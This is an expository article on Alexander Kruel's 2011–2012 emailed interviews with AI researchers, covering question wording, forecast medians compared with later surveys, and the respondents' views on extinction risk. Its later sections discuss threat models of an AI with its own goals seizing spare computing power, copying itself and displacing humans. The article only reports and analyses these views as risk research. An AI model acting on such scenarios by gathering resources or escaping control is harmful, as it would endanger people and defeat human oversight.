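# Alexander Kruel's emailed interviews with AI researchers on risk, 2011–2012

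## How the interviews were made and what they asked

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing artificial intelligence (AI) researchers a short list of questions. He asked when machines might match people at intellectual work, whether such machines could then improve themselves far beyond human ability, and how likely they were to cause human extinction. He posted the answers on LessWrong, an internet forum where he used the name XiXiDu. The research group AI Impacts counted 37 respondents in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). Twenty of them gave a full set of dates, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035. Most respondents seem to have found extinction through AI implausible.

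Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. Kruel asked when human-level AI would arrive, and he changed his definition of it as the series went on. The interviews were informal expert elicitation, the practice of asking specialists for their judgements, often as probabilities, about something that nobody can yet measure.

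In 2011, LessWrong was a community blog about human rationality. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SIAI argued that AGI could be catastrophic unless its builders first worked out how to give it safe goals, and forum members debated that argument constantly. Kruel held no post at SIAI or at any university. The Icelandic research institute IIIM called him a self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, its notice about one of the interviews. He had donated to SIAI a few times while doubting its claims about explosive self-improvement. He also let SIAI see his emails and asked it for help when a respondent needed an answer.

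Evidence of what working AI researchers thought of SIAI's argument was largely hearsay. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had written that the only people he knew who expected an early, toddler-level AGI to turn itself into a superhuman one were associated with SIAI. Other forum members could report a talk they had heard or a brief conversation at an event. The few surveys were about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts lists five from before 2011. The first, in 1972, covered 67 AI and computer science researchers, and the next was not until 2005. The last had 21 participants from an AGI conference, which would be expected to attract people who thought AGI was within reach.

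### The letter to Marvin Minsky

The series started as a letter to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and a professor at MIT. Kruel posted a draft on LessWrong and asked readers to improve it and suggest better questions. His stated purpose at that point was to raise awareness of the risks. By the time he published answers, he also wanted to measure that awareness. *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011) opens with his statement that he was writing to experts "to raise and estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". These aims conflict, because the arguments used to raise awareness can bias a measurement of it.

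The first draft supplied a lot of arguments. Kruel apologised for intruding on Minsky's privacy, cited the passage in the standard textbook *AI: A Modern Approach* on AI as a possible end of the human race, described SIAI's work on self-modifying systems, and asked Minsky to answer "with this in mind". He then listed ten references, nine of which led to SIAI, LessWrong or Yudkowsky.

Readers suggested many changes to Kruel's draft email to Minsky. They told him to replace "Mr" with "Dr" and to drop the apology. One questioned the passage on SIAI, since Minsky would already know the material and it would probably prime his estimates. Another found the reference list patronising for a man of Minsky's standing. Two objected to a promise that Kruel would never use the answers to cast "a damning light" on Minsky, because it would raise the suspicion it was meant to calm. Several wanted to cut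 the first question, which asked whether Minsky agreed that people should take the risks very seriously. Few people would tell a stranger that they disagreed. Kruel accepted most of these suggestions and posted two revisions. The second contained little more than a statement of purpose, the questions, a request for permission to publish and an offer of further reading.

Kruel left one substantive criticism unresolved. In the draft, he asked for the probability that an AI at or below human level would raise itself to massive superhuman intelligence "within a matter of hours or days". A reader pointed out that the usual scenario started from an AI already well above human level and allowed weeks or months. Kruel replied that he had not yet read the main debate on the subject, between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and had inferred the scenario from what people thought of Goertzel's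 approach. He kept the hours and days in every later version, though he soon added a third option of less than five years.

Minsky never replied. Readers had already proposed other recipients, among them the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Kruel turned the letter into a template, which is reproduced on LessWrong's page on the series. He told each recipient that he wanted to learn how academics perceived AGI and its possible risks, and was curious about their opinion "as a noted expert". He said that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic relationship and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. He asked permission to publish "in order to estimate" academic awareness, but did not mention the other half of his aim. He also named the people he had already interviewed.

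Kruel had no fixed rule for choosing whom to write to. He said he wrote to well-cited and well-known researchers, authors of relevant papers, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for technical terms, people LessWrong readers suggested, and anyone those people linked to on their own sites. A few respondents contacted him first. He said he posted every answer he had permission to post, and he invited readers to name more candidates as a check against cherry-picking. After publication, he asked respondents to check their answers for mistakes. He rarely edited the answers himself, and he apologised publicly after wrongly changing a word in one from John Tromp, a computer scientist known for his work on the game of Go.

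Kruel posted the answers in batches while he was still sending emails, so later respondents could read earlier answers, and some did. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, said he had been enjoying the other replies. Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher whose answers were in the previous batch. Anyone tallying the answers is therefore not counting fully independent opinions.

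### How the questions changed

Kruel's earliest list, discussed in the Minsky thread, had five questions, none about dates. The published interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, began with a question about the probability of "us being wiped out by badly done AI". Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, received eight questions, the first about dates. Kruel sent a slightly different list to the respondents in the first two group posts, which collected several people's answers under each question, and later cut the list to six questions.

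| Subject | Legg's version | First two group posts | Final six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence | The same, for "roughly human-level" machine intelligence | The same, for AI about as good as people, or better and perhaps unevenly so, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming |
| Beyond human level | No separate question | No separate question | How much harder it would be to build something substantially better; whether AI will overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research |
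| Self-modification | Chance that a human-level AGI makes itself massively superhuman within hours, days or under five years | The same | The same periods, for an AI that starts at roughly professional human competence in general reasoning |
| Harm | Chance of "negative" and "extremely negative" consequences from badly done AI | Chance of human extinction from badly done AI | Chance of human extinction within 100 years, given self-modifying AI without a proof of safety |
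| Safety work | Whether provably friendly AI should come before AGI; how much money the risks call for | The same, with money moved to an explanatory remark | How important it is to research the risks before trying to build an AI capable of radical self-modification |
| Other matters | Comparison with other threats to human survival; current awareness of AI risk; a milestone five years short of human level | The same, plus, in the second post, familiarity with formal theories of optimal AI | None |

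The phrase "human-level" caused the most trouble. Hayes rejected the idea that intelligence comes in levels. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, instead gave dates for when AI would be able to do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. Kruel asked LessWrong for help again. One interim draft used the phrase "human-level efficient cross-domain optimization competence", which is LessWrong jargon for intelligence, and William Uther, an AI researcher, received a list containing it. Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, proposed cutting that draft's dozen questions to six so that fewer people would give up on them. Kruel's final six questions cover the same ground as Muehlhauser's selection.

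The new definition named four activities: science, mathematics, engineering and programming. An AI needs these skills to design a better AI, the possibility that worried SIAI, and the definition no longer suggested a machine that resembles a person. But read strictly, "roughly as good as humans" describes only a machine that equals people in all four fields at once, and computers have tended to be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. After the fourth group post, a reader suggested adding "or better, perhaps unevenly", which made human ability the minimum. Kruel agreed, and the page history of *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, the wiki entry he created for the series, shows the addition. Most of the published forecasts came before that change, and some came before the four fields were named, so any median across the whole series combines answers to different questions.

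The question about harm went through more versions. Kruel asked Legg for two conditional probabilities, the chance of a "negative" outcome and the chance of an "extremely negative" one, given "badly done AI". He defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering, so he ranked suffering as worse. For the group posts he asked only about extinction. He also defined "badly done" as AGI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". Nobody knew how to prove such a system safe, so the definition covered any self-modifying AGI that anyone then had a prospect of building, however careful the builders.

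When Kruel put the later wording up for comment, a reader could not tell whether he wanted the overall chance that such an AI would wipe out humanity, the chance given that someone had built one, or the chance that the first one built would do it. The answers can lie far apart. The overall chance is the product of two others:

P(extinction and such an AI) = P(such an AI) × P(extinction | such an AI)

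Someone who sees a 10% chance that anyone builds the machine, and a 50% chance of extinction if they do, should answer 5% to the first reading and 50% to the second. Kruel adopted the second reading and printed the formula beside the question. He later added "within 100 years" after Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, objected that the probability of human extinction at some time is 1. Korb's answer appears under the amended question in the fourth group post, although he had answered the version without a time limit.

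Kruel also dropped his question about provably friendly AI, meaning AI proven to act in line with human values. Readers doubted that researchers would know what the phrase meant, and he replaced the question with one about the importance of research into the risks. Respondents in the third group post had already answered the old question. The fourth post includes both versions, numbered "Q5" and "Q5-old", and then has a separate section for two people who had answered the whole original list.

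### Who answered, and when

LessWrong's page lists 36 names. Many are professors with long careers in mainstream AI, such as Nilsson at Stanford, Alan Bundy at Edinburgh, Hector Levesque, Paul Cohen and Michael Littman. Others were trying to build AGI or working on its theory, such as Legg, Schmidhuber, Pei Wang and Laurent Orseau. A smaller group came from outside the field, including the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the historian Richard Carrier. AI Impacts classified the 27 respondents whose forecasts were detailed enough for a dataset of predictions: 10 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. AGI researchers make up a much larger share of those 27 than of the AI profession at large.

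AI Impacts counts 37 people, one more than the list, but does not name them all, so the extra person is hard to trace. Not everyone on the list answered the questions. Bundy preferred to challenge the assumptions behind them and sent general remarks instead.

*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), a later LessWrong collection, contains ten of the posts. Four are group posts with 22 respondents in total, and six are interviews with one person each. The other eight people on the list, including Gowers and Wasserman, gave interviews that Kruel published elsewhere and never copied to LessWrong.

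XiXiDu posted the Schmidhuber interview on 15 June 2011. The group posts followed around the turn of the year. Nilsson's answers, in the second group post, link to an article from October 2011, and Uther's, in the third, link to a *New York Times* piece from 8 January 2012. Gyrodiot dates the whole series to 2011–2013, while AI Impacts describes it as "probably ending in 2012". The ten LessWrong posts all fall within about a year, so any interview from 2013 would be one that Kruel published elsewhere.

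## When the respondents expected human-level AI

Kruel collected twenty full sets of dates, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. He had asked respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress and that political and economic conditions would support it. AI Impacts took the medians from a spreadsheet of Luke Muehlhauser's and published them in December 2014.

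AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue of 20 surveys, lists 37 participants for Kruel's, but 17 of them contributed nothing to the medians. Levesque's answer on dates was "No idea". David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, said only that human-level AI always comes later than people think it will. Hayes thought that nobody would ever build an accurate copy of a human personality, mostly because nobody needs one, and leaving out a "never" like this makes a median earlier.

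AI Impacts also gives two figures for the share of respondents who were AGI researchers. Its count of 10 among 27 comes to 37%, but in its catalogue of surveys it puts the share at "around half". Both would be right if all ten AGI researchers were among the twenty who gave full answers, but AI Impacts does not say whether they were. The share matters because AGI researchers gave much earlier dates than the other respondents.

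### Seven of the forecasts

Seven of the full answers show the difference. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, answered 20, 100 and 200 years. The table counts these from 2011.

| Respondent | Work | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Theory of AGI | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Pei Wang | Building general-purpose AI | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Independent scientist, author of a book on AGI | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
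| Nils Nilsson | Search, planning and robotics | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Robotics | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Michael Littman | Machine learning | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Tim Finin | Computer science | 2031 | 2111 | 2211 |

The median 50% date of these seven is 2050. For Legg, Wang and Hall, whose work was closest to AGI, it is 2030. For the other four it is 2057, halfway between Rohrer's date and Littman's. These medians are calculated here from the published answers, and neither Kruel nor AI Impacts has endorsed them. Rohrer is the hardest to classify, since he was interested in robots that learn from experience in unstructured surroundings. Moving him to the AGI group leaves its median at 2030 and raises the other group's to 2062.

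The median of the seven is fifteen years later than the median of the twenty. If Muehlhauser's spreadsheet includes all seven, at least seven of the other thirteen people must have answered 2035 or earlier. Kruel's headline date therefore depends heavily on how many AGI researchers he wrote to and persuaded to reply.

AI Impacts found a similar split when it sorted Kruel's respondents by field. Its page *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a collection of 65 public predictions, gives a median of 2031 for his AGI researchers and 2062 for his other AI researchers. Across all the predictions made since 2000, the gap is smaller, at 18 years. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the collection has only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers from that period, and Kruel's respondents probably make up most of each group.

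AGI researchers might expect early success because optimists choose the field, or because people underestimate how long their own projects will take. These researchers might also know more about the problem. AI Impacts gave bias a lot of weight, judging in *AI Timelines* that AI experts probably expect human-level AI too soon, AGI experts even more so, and that the error could amount to decades.

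### Other surveys of the time

Kruel's 2035 is the earliest median 50% date in AI Impacts' catalogue. The surveys closest to it in time, with the number of people behind each set of medians, were these:

| Survey | Year | People | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference | 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, Oxford | 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
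| Kruel's interviews | 2011–2012 | 20 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI conferences, Oxford | 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 2012 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Highly cited AI authors | 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Greek Association for AI | 2013 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |

The row for highly cited authors differs from the one in AI Impacts' catalogue, which gives 2022, 2040 and 2075. The original figures come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a poll of four groups that drew 170 replies from 549 people. The catalogue's dates are the medians for all 170 replies, not just those from the highly cited authors. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, has the same error. The error makes it look as if Kruel's respondents expected human-level AI only five years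 earlier than the field's most cited authors did, when the gap was fifteen years.

Part of that gap may come from how the surveys defined human-level AI. Kruel's later definition covered only four technical fields, and AI Impacts notes that a machine could become good at those before it matched people at everything. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Nilsson had used a similar test in his answer to Kruel, 80% of human jobs, and his 50% date of 2050 is the same as the highly cited authors'. But the definition can't explain the whole gap. Participants at the 2009 AGI conference gave a median of 2045 for AI that could do research worthy of a Nobel prize. That is a harder scientific target than Kruel's, but the group was at least as enthusiastic as his respondents.

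Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky, instead asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. Around half said 5–10%. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years. Finin's 90% date is about that far off, but nearly all the other forecasts are much earlier. Hanson's method doesn't require researchers to predict anything, but it assumes that progress will continue at the same pace.

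Müller and Bostrom had another reason to distrust such surveys. Predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Kruel's median date was 23 or 24 years away when his respondents answered. By 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts had combined the known individual predictions and surveys in one chart, and a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted that they clustered around 2040–2050. AI Impacts lists Kruel's interviews as both individual predictions and a survey, so some of the clustering may come from counting the same people twice.

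### Surveys since 2022

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Based on 1,714 answers, the median dates were 2027 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2047 for a 50% chance. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. The survey set a much higher bar than Kruel did, because machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

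The dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2023 survey and Kruel's interviews are only two years apart. But the 2023 median for a 90% chance was 2186, more than a century after the 2070 date from Kruel's interviews. Kruel's respondents were much more confident that human-level AI would come within about a lifetime.

Wording also affected the later dates. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, people's answers had medians of at least 2056 when they were asked about machines that could do every task, and at least 2106 when they were asked about automating particular occupations. Kruel's medians also depend partly on how he phrased his questions.

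Forecasts outside the surveys moved faster. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. The 2033 date is two years earlier than Kruel's median. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

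Expert surveys in 2025 still found wide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI helped to solve one of the problems the year after the survey.

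### The forecasts in late 2026

That problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also describes proofs that major classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty, a proposed framework for quantum gravity and many solved conjectures, all within ten days. A 16-year-old student solved some of the conjectures using AI on her laptop.

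Progress in programming has been similar. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong review of forecasts for that year, includes the judgement that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Models have improved considerably since then.

The evidence on research work is more mixed. VentureBeat reports that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. William Uther expected this division of labour, telling Kruel that people would always have some role in science, like that of programme managers, who decide at a high level what research to do. Cohen thought it very likely that machines would do much of the creative work in some areas of science, and that this would be easier than giving a household robot common sense. Neither Uther nor Cohen gave Kruel a date, so the medians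 exclude two of the answers that have held up best.

By Kruel's final definition, AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, and it is no longer far-fetched to argue that it has reached human level. A stricter reader would wait for a system that chooses good research questions and carries out engineering projects without human direction. AI is further from passing Nilsson's test, because it can't yet do 80% of human jobs. The median forecast of 2035 looks more likely to be too late than too early for Kruel's narrow definition, though it is too early to judge for Nilsson's.

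This does not fit well with AI Impacts' view that the experts were probably decades too optimistic. Recent short-range forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on world politics underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Here too, the people building AI were more accurate than outside observers, though an 18-month forecast is a different exercise from a 20-year one.

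None of this proves any respondent right or wrong. Someone who gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 thought it unlikely but possible, so neither outcome would show that the estimate was wrong. The usual way to check such estimates is to collect many separate predictions and see whether about one in ten of those made at 10% comes true. Kruel's respondents all predicted the same event, so their twenty forecasts will yield only one result.

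A single result can still favour one forecast over another, by the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasters gave it. Wang put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 50%. Rohrer's 10% date was 2032, so he put it at 10% or less. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, the evidence favours Wang by a factor of at least 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Rohrer by at least 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Legg's 10% date of 2018 passed without human-level AI, but this was only weak evidence against his forecast. Even compared with someone who had thought it impossible by then, the factor is only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Missing a 90% date is stronger evidence against a forecast. Hall's was 2040, and if that year passes without human-level AI, he will have given the actual outcome only a 10% chance.

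### Milestones on the way

Kruel also asked many of his respondents for a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Levesque, who had no idea about dates, named reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. Language models now read well above that level. According to the LessWrong review of forecasts for 2025, AI could perhaps already pass a reading-comprehension task set by a sceptic. If Levesque's milestone was reached by 2025, he would expect human-level AI by 2030. That conditional forecast is still open, and it is much bolder than his answer on dates.

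Finin's milestone was "a well constructed, open ended turing test", in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Chatbots can easily hold an ordinary conversation, but a well-constructed test could run for days and include any task that the judge can describe. A machine that could do most human jobs would probably pass, as Müller and Bostrom noted, but a machine could also pass without being able to do those jobs. Finin's answers also imply oddly different dates. He put the 50% date about a century away, but if a machine passed his test this year, his milestone would imply human-level AI by about 2031.

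Hayes said that AI had no milestones, only slow and steady progress. Rohrer thought that once a robot could learn from experience in a complex, unstructured environment, human-level AI might be 20 years away. Nilsson expected many separate milestones, but he said that the work of Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Hawkins on layered networks modelled on the brain's cortex was "on the right track". Hinton and Ng were working on deep learning, the approach behind today's language models.

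### Legg's 2028

Legg's forecast has lasted longer than any other in the series. Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told Kruel that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. TIME cited the interview in a 2023 profile of Legg, who told the magazine that he still held the prediction. He had first made it more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That was about ten years before Kruel interviewed him.

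Legg also published a more detailed version of his forecast on 31 December 2011. It was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. Measured from the start of 2012, that curve reaches 90% at about 2036. He had given Kruel 2050 as his 90% date, so either he was less sure than the curve implied or he meant the curve only as a sketch.

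In the same post Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned, and would solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities but had not combined them in one machine. LessWrong readers later suggested that DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, met or nearly met the description, which would make Legg's prediction about three years too early. Gato was a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm.

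Fortune (2025) still gave Shane Legg's median forecast for AGI as 2028. In a later interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he specified that he meant "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected it to take another three to six years to reach "full AGI", which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

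In 2011 he had told Kruel that "human level" was a rather vague term, and that a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. In his later scale, he assumed that AI would gain ordinary abilities before exceptional ones. AI has not developed in that order, since it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while still failing at some routine office work.

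## What the respondents said about danger

Legg worried about AI more than most of the people Kruel interviewed. He took the question about extinction to mean extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest threat to human survival this century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

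Several respondents dismissed the risk of extinction. Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea "ludicrous". Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world, and Littman put the chance at practically nothing. Monica Anderson, who had founded a company to work on machine understanding of language, answered 0.00%. Others gave small probabilities. Rohrer said less than 1%, Finin 0.001 (0.1%) and Nilsson 0.01% for the current century. Peter Gacs, a theorist of computation, said about 1%. He expected machines to make people irrelevant, but thought the machines would then have no reason to eradicate people.

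Some respondents rated the risk as low without giving a number. Levesque called it low because other causes of extinction were much more likely. Cohen said "near zero" and expected people to wreck their own universities and research base before anyone could build a dangerous machine. Hall could imagine extinction only if a military built AI into a doomsday device and another military called its bluff.

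Wang declined to give a probability because he thought the word had no mathematical meaning here. He accepted that AI could lead to human extinction, but said that physics, chemistry and biology had all produced ways to cause it too, and that nobody proposed halting those sciences until they were safe.

Michael Dyer, a professor who worked on language understanding, was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and said they would then survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". He reasoned that any civilisation that lasts long enough will build synthetic minds, because living bodies cope badly with long space voyages. Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, gave the highest figure, "ultimately 95%", but he was describing the slow replacement of humans by artificial life, and he hoped humanity would survive long enough for that to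 happen. He thought people were safe from an AI takeover this century.

### Did most of them find extinction implausible?

AI Impacts wrote that most respondents appeared to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. It printed eleven abridged answers and called the selection arbitrary, which seems right. The answers come from everyone in the first group post, the four people in the third who answered the questions, and the first four people in the fourth to answer the final extinction question. AI Impacts skipped the second group post and all the single-person interviews, so it left out Legg and Loveland, but also Nilsson, Bentley, Littman and Anderson, who thought the risk tiny or nonexistent.

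The fuller count below covers 26 people, made up of the 22 in the group posts plus Legg, Schmidhuber, Littman and Abram Demski, a doctoral student in computer science. The grouping is a judgement, and a few people could fit in a different group.

| Answer on extinction | Respondents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or a figure of about 1% or less | Hayes, Anderson, Littman, Nilsson, Finin, Demski, Rohrer, Gacs | 8 |
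| Low or unlikely, in words | Bentley, Levesque, Cohen, Hall, Uther | 5 |
| Reassuring, but with a condition or a limit | Plaisted, Tromp, Korb, Orseau, Loosemore | 5 |
| A serious possibility, or worse | Legg, Dyer, Loveland, Ozkural | 4 |
| No clear answer | Wang, Pape, Schmidhuber, Bundy | 4 |

Half of the 26 plainly found extinction implausible. Those 13 were 59% of the 22 who gave a clear answer. Adding the five conditional answers raises the total to 18 of 26, or 69%. AI Impacts' statement therefore holds, but by a smaller margin than its selection suggests.

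Some respondents attached important conditions to their answers. Tromp spoke only about his own lifetime. Orseau thought the risk would be "pretty low" as long as people took it seriously, which is close to what SIAI was asking them to do. Korb saw every prospect of building an AI that behaved reasonably, but in the next sentence, which AI Impacts cut, he urged people to make sure they did a good job. Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher, rejected the question because he believed that any design with unstable motives would fail long before it was intelligent enough to be dangerous.

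The count excludes ten named respondents, including Franklin, Gowers and Wasserman. Two of the ten, Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird, were probably reassuring, since IIIM wrote that their interview "helped dispel some concerns". Among the 26 counted, only Legg and Loveland gave figures that reached 10%. In a 2023 survey, by contrast, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

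Some respondents who thought extinction unlikely still saw value in work on safety. Korb called it "the key issue in the ethics of AI" and said AI research might have to stop if nobody could make a good case for going ahead. Loosemore thought it absolutely essential to make AI friendly, and Plaisted wanted an ethical system built into robots. But Finin and Hayes saw no need to solve the problem first, and Rohrer wanted no more money for it.

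### What a small number means

Kruel asked how likely extinction was if someone built badly done AI. Nilsson answered 0.01% for "the current century", which sounds like the overall chance. To get the figure Kruel wanted, one has to divide that by the chance that anyone builds such an AI this century.

Someone could give Nilsson's answer of 0.01% because he thought badly done AI was nearly harmless, or because he thought it was unlikely to be built. If it has a 50% chance of being built, the risk once it is built is 0.01% / 0.5 = 0.02%. If it has only a 1% chance, that risk is 0.01% / 0.01 = 1%, fifty times higher.

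His other answers suggest that he expected superhuman AI to be harmless. He gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2100, and a 90% chance that it would then make itself massively superhuman within five years. Together, these give an 81% chance of massively superhuman AI. If his entire 0.01% estimate for extinction comes from such AI, the chance of extinction if it is built is about 1 in 8,000. Two LessWrong readers found this combination odd. Another defended it, arguing that a machine able to do most jobs might aim only to fill its orders, much as an office supplier sells paperclips without wanting to fill the world with them.

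Nilsson still wanted spending on safety to start at once and grow "vastly" as AGI came closer. This is consistent with thinking the probability of disaster is small, because even a 0.01% chance of killing all seven billion people alive in 2011 amounts to an expected loss of 700,000 lives.

Demski showed how he reached his number. He listed five conditions under which extinction would be quite likely, and gave each a rough probability:

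- The AI has long-term goals of its own (0.1).
- Nobody has socialised it (0.1).
- It finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9).
- It has a goal that implies human extinction (0.5).
- It has no equally capable rivals (0.1).

The product is 0.00045. He first published 0.000045 but corrected it after a reader noticed an extra factor of 0.1. He then rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other routes to extinction.

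Multiplying a long chain of probabilities almost always gives a small answer, and it is valid only if each probability is conditional on all the earlier factors. Demski's factors are probably connected. He thought that an AI with a long, human-like upbringing might have many peers, so an AI that nobody had socialised may be more likely to be alone. If that raised the last factor from 0.1 to 0.5, the product would be 0.00225, five times as large.

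Demski admitted that he had been "listing factors which might plausibly reduce the risk", and wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for them. He had a personal reason to look for them. A few years earlier he had offered to work with Yudkowsky on the logical foundations of reasoning. Yudkowsky asked him by phone whether he would publish the correct logic if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky considered that too risky for them to work together. Afterwards Demski estimated the risk to convince himself that it was rational to carry on, and his estimate only just favoured doing so.

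### Could a machine improve itself that fast?

The respondents were more divided on self-modification, which SIAI's argument relied on heavily, than on extinction. Nilsson gave a human-level machine a 5% chance of becoming massively superhuman within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. Loosemore called it a near certainty if the builders used good methods. Levesque thought the chances were good. Cohen was "quite sure" that a machine that really understood what it read would overtake people within days, weeks or months, but he thought such a machine was still far off.

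All four saw little danger of extinction. They accepted the step in SIAI's argument that outsiders tend to find most far-fetched, but disagreed with SIAI about what a superhuman machine would do.

Hayes, Bentley and Anderson rejected the idea of rapid self-improvement altogether. Hayes said that learning makes people better informed but no more intelligent, and that the same was true of machines. Finin gave rapid self-improvement a 1% chance within five years. Legg thought that human engineers would probably take the first machine well past human level, after which it might improve itself very fast or not at all. He said that even a theoretically perfect algorithm might gain less and less intelligence from each increase in computing power.

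Littman objected that intelligence can't grow by introspection alone, because a machine has to try things in the world and see what works, which takes time. Tromp also expected self-modification to need plenty of "real-life interaction", and Hall said that experiments and data limited science more than brainpower did. In the comments, Kruel similarly doubted that a hundred modern scientists and strategists, sent back in time with machine guns, could destroy the Roman Empire, because they would run out of ammunition.

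Some experiments are quick, however. A program can test a change to its own code on a computer, and a proof doesn't need a laboratory. Uther noted that a machine learning social skills could talk to everyone on the planet at once, though he thought some kinds of learning could not be split up this way. Littman's objection is therefore strong against a leap within hours in biology or politics, but much weaker against one in mathematics or programming. Five years also leaves time for many experiments of any kind.

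Uther also argued that a research lab with 50 people is already smarter than one person and can work on building better labs, and he asked why this had not led to a runaway "research lab singularity". He meant the question to make people think, and suggested that one might already be under way. He added that years of having an internet connection had not yet made him superhuman.

Unlike a lab's best researcher, a human-level AI could be copied quickly. Hall pointed out that its owner could make 20,000 copies and organise them like a large company, and Loosemore that engineers could run it faster. Demski's estimates depended almost entirely on whether the machine could copy itself or get more hardware. If it could, he put the chance of massive improvement at 90%. With a fixed amount of processing power, he put it very near zero, even over five years. Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist who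 was trying to build a general AI, warned that exponential growth in speed might bring only linear growth in intelligence.

### Drives and off switches

Hayes also thought that even a superintelligent machine would be safe, because it would have no feelings about people, friendly or hostile, and no ambition unless its builders gave it some. He compared it to an "unworldly boffin" who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone.

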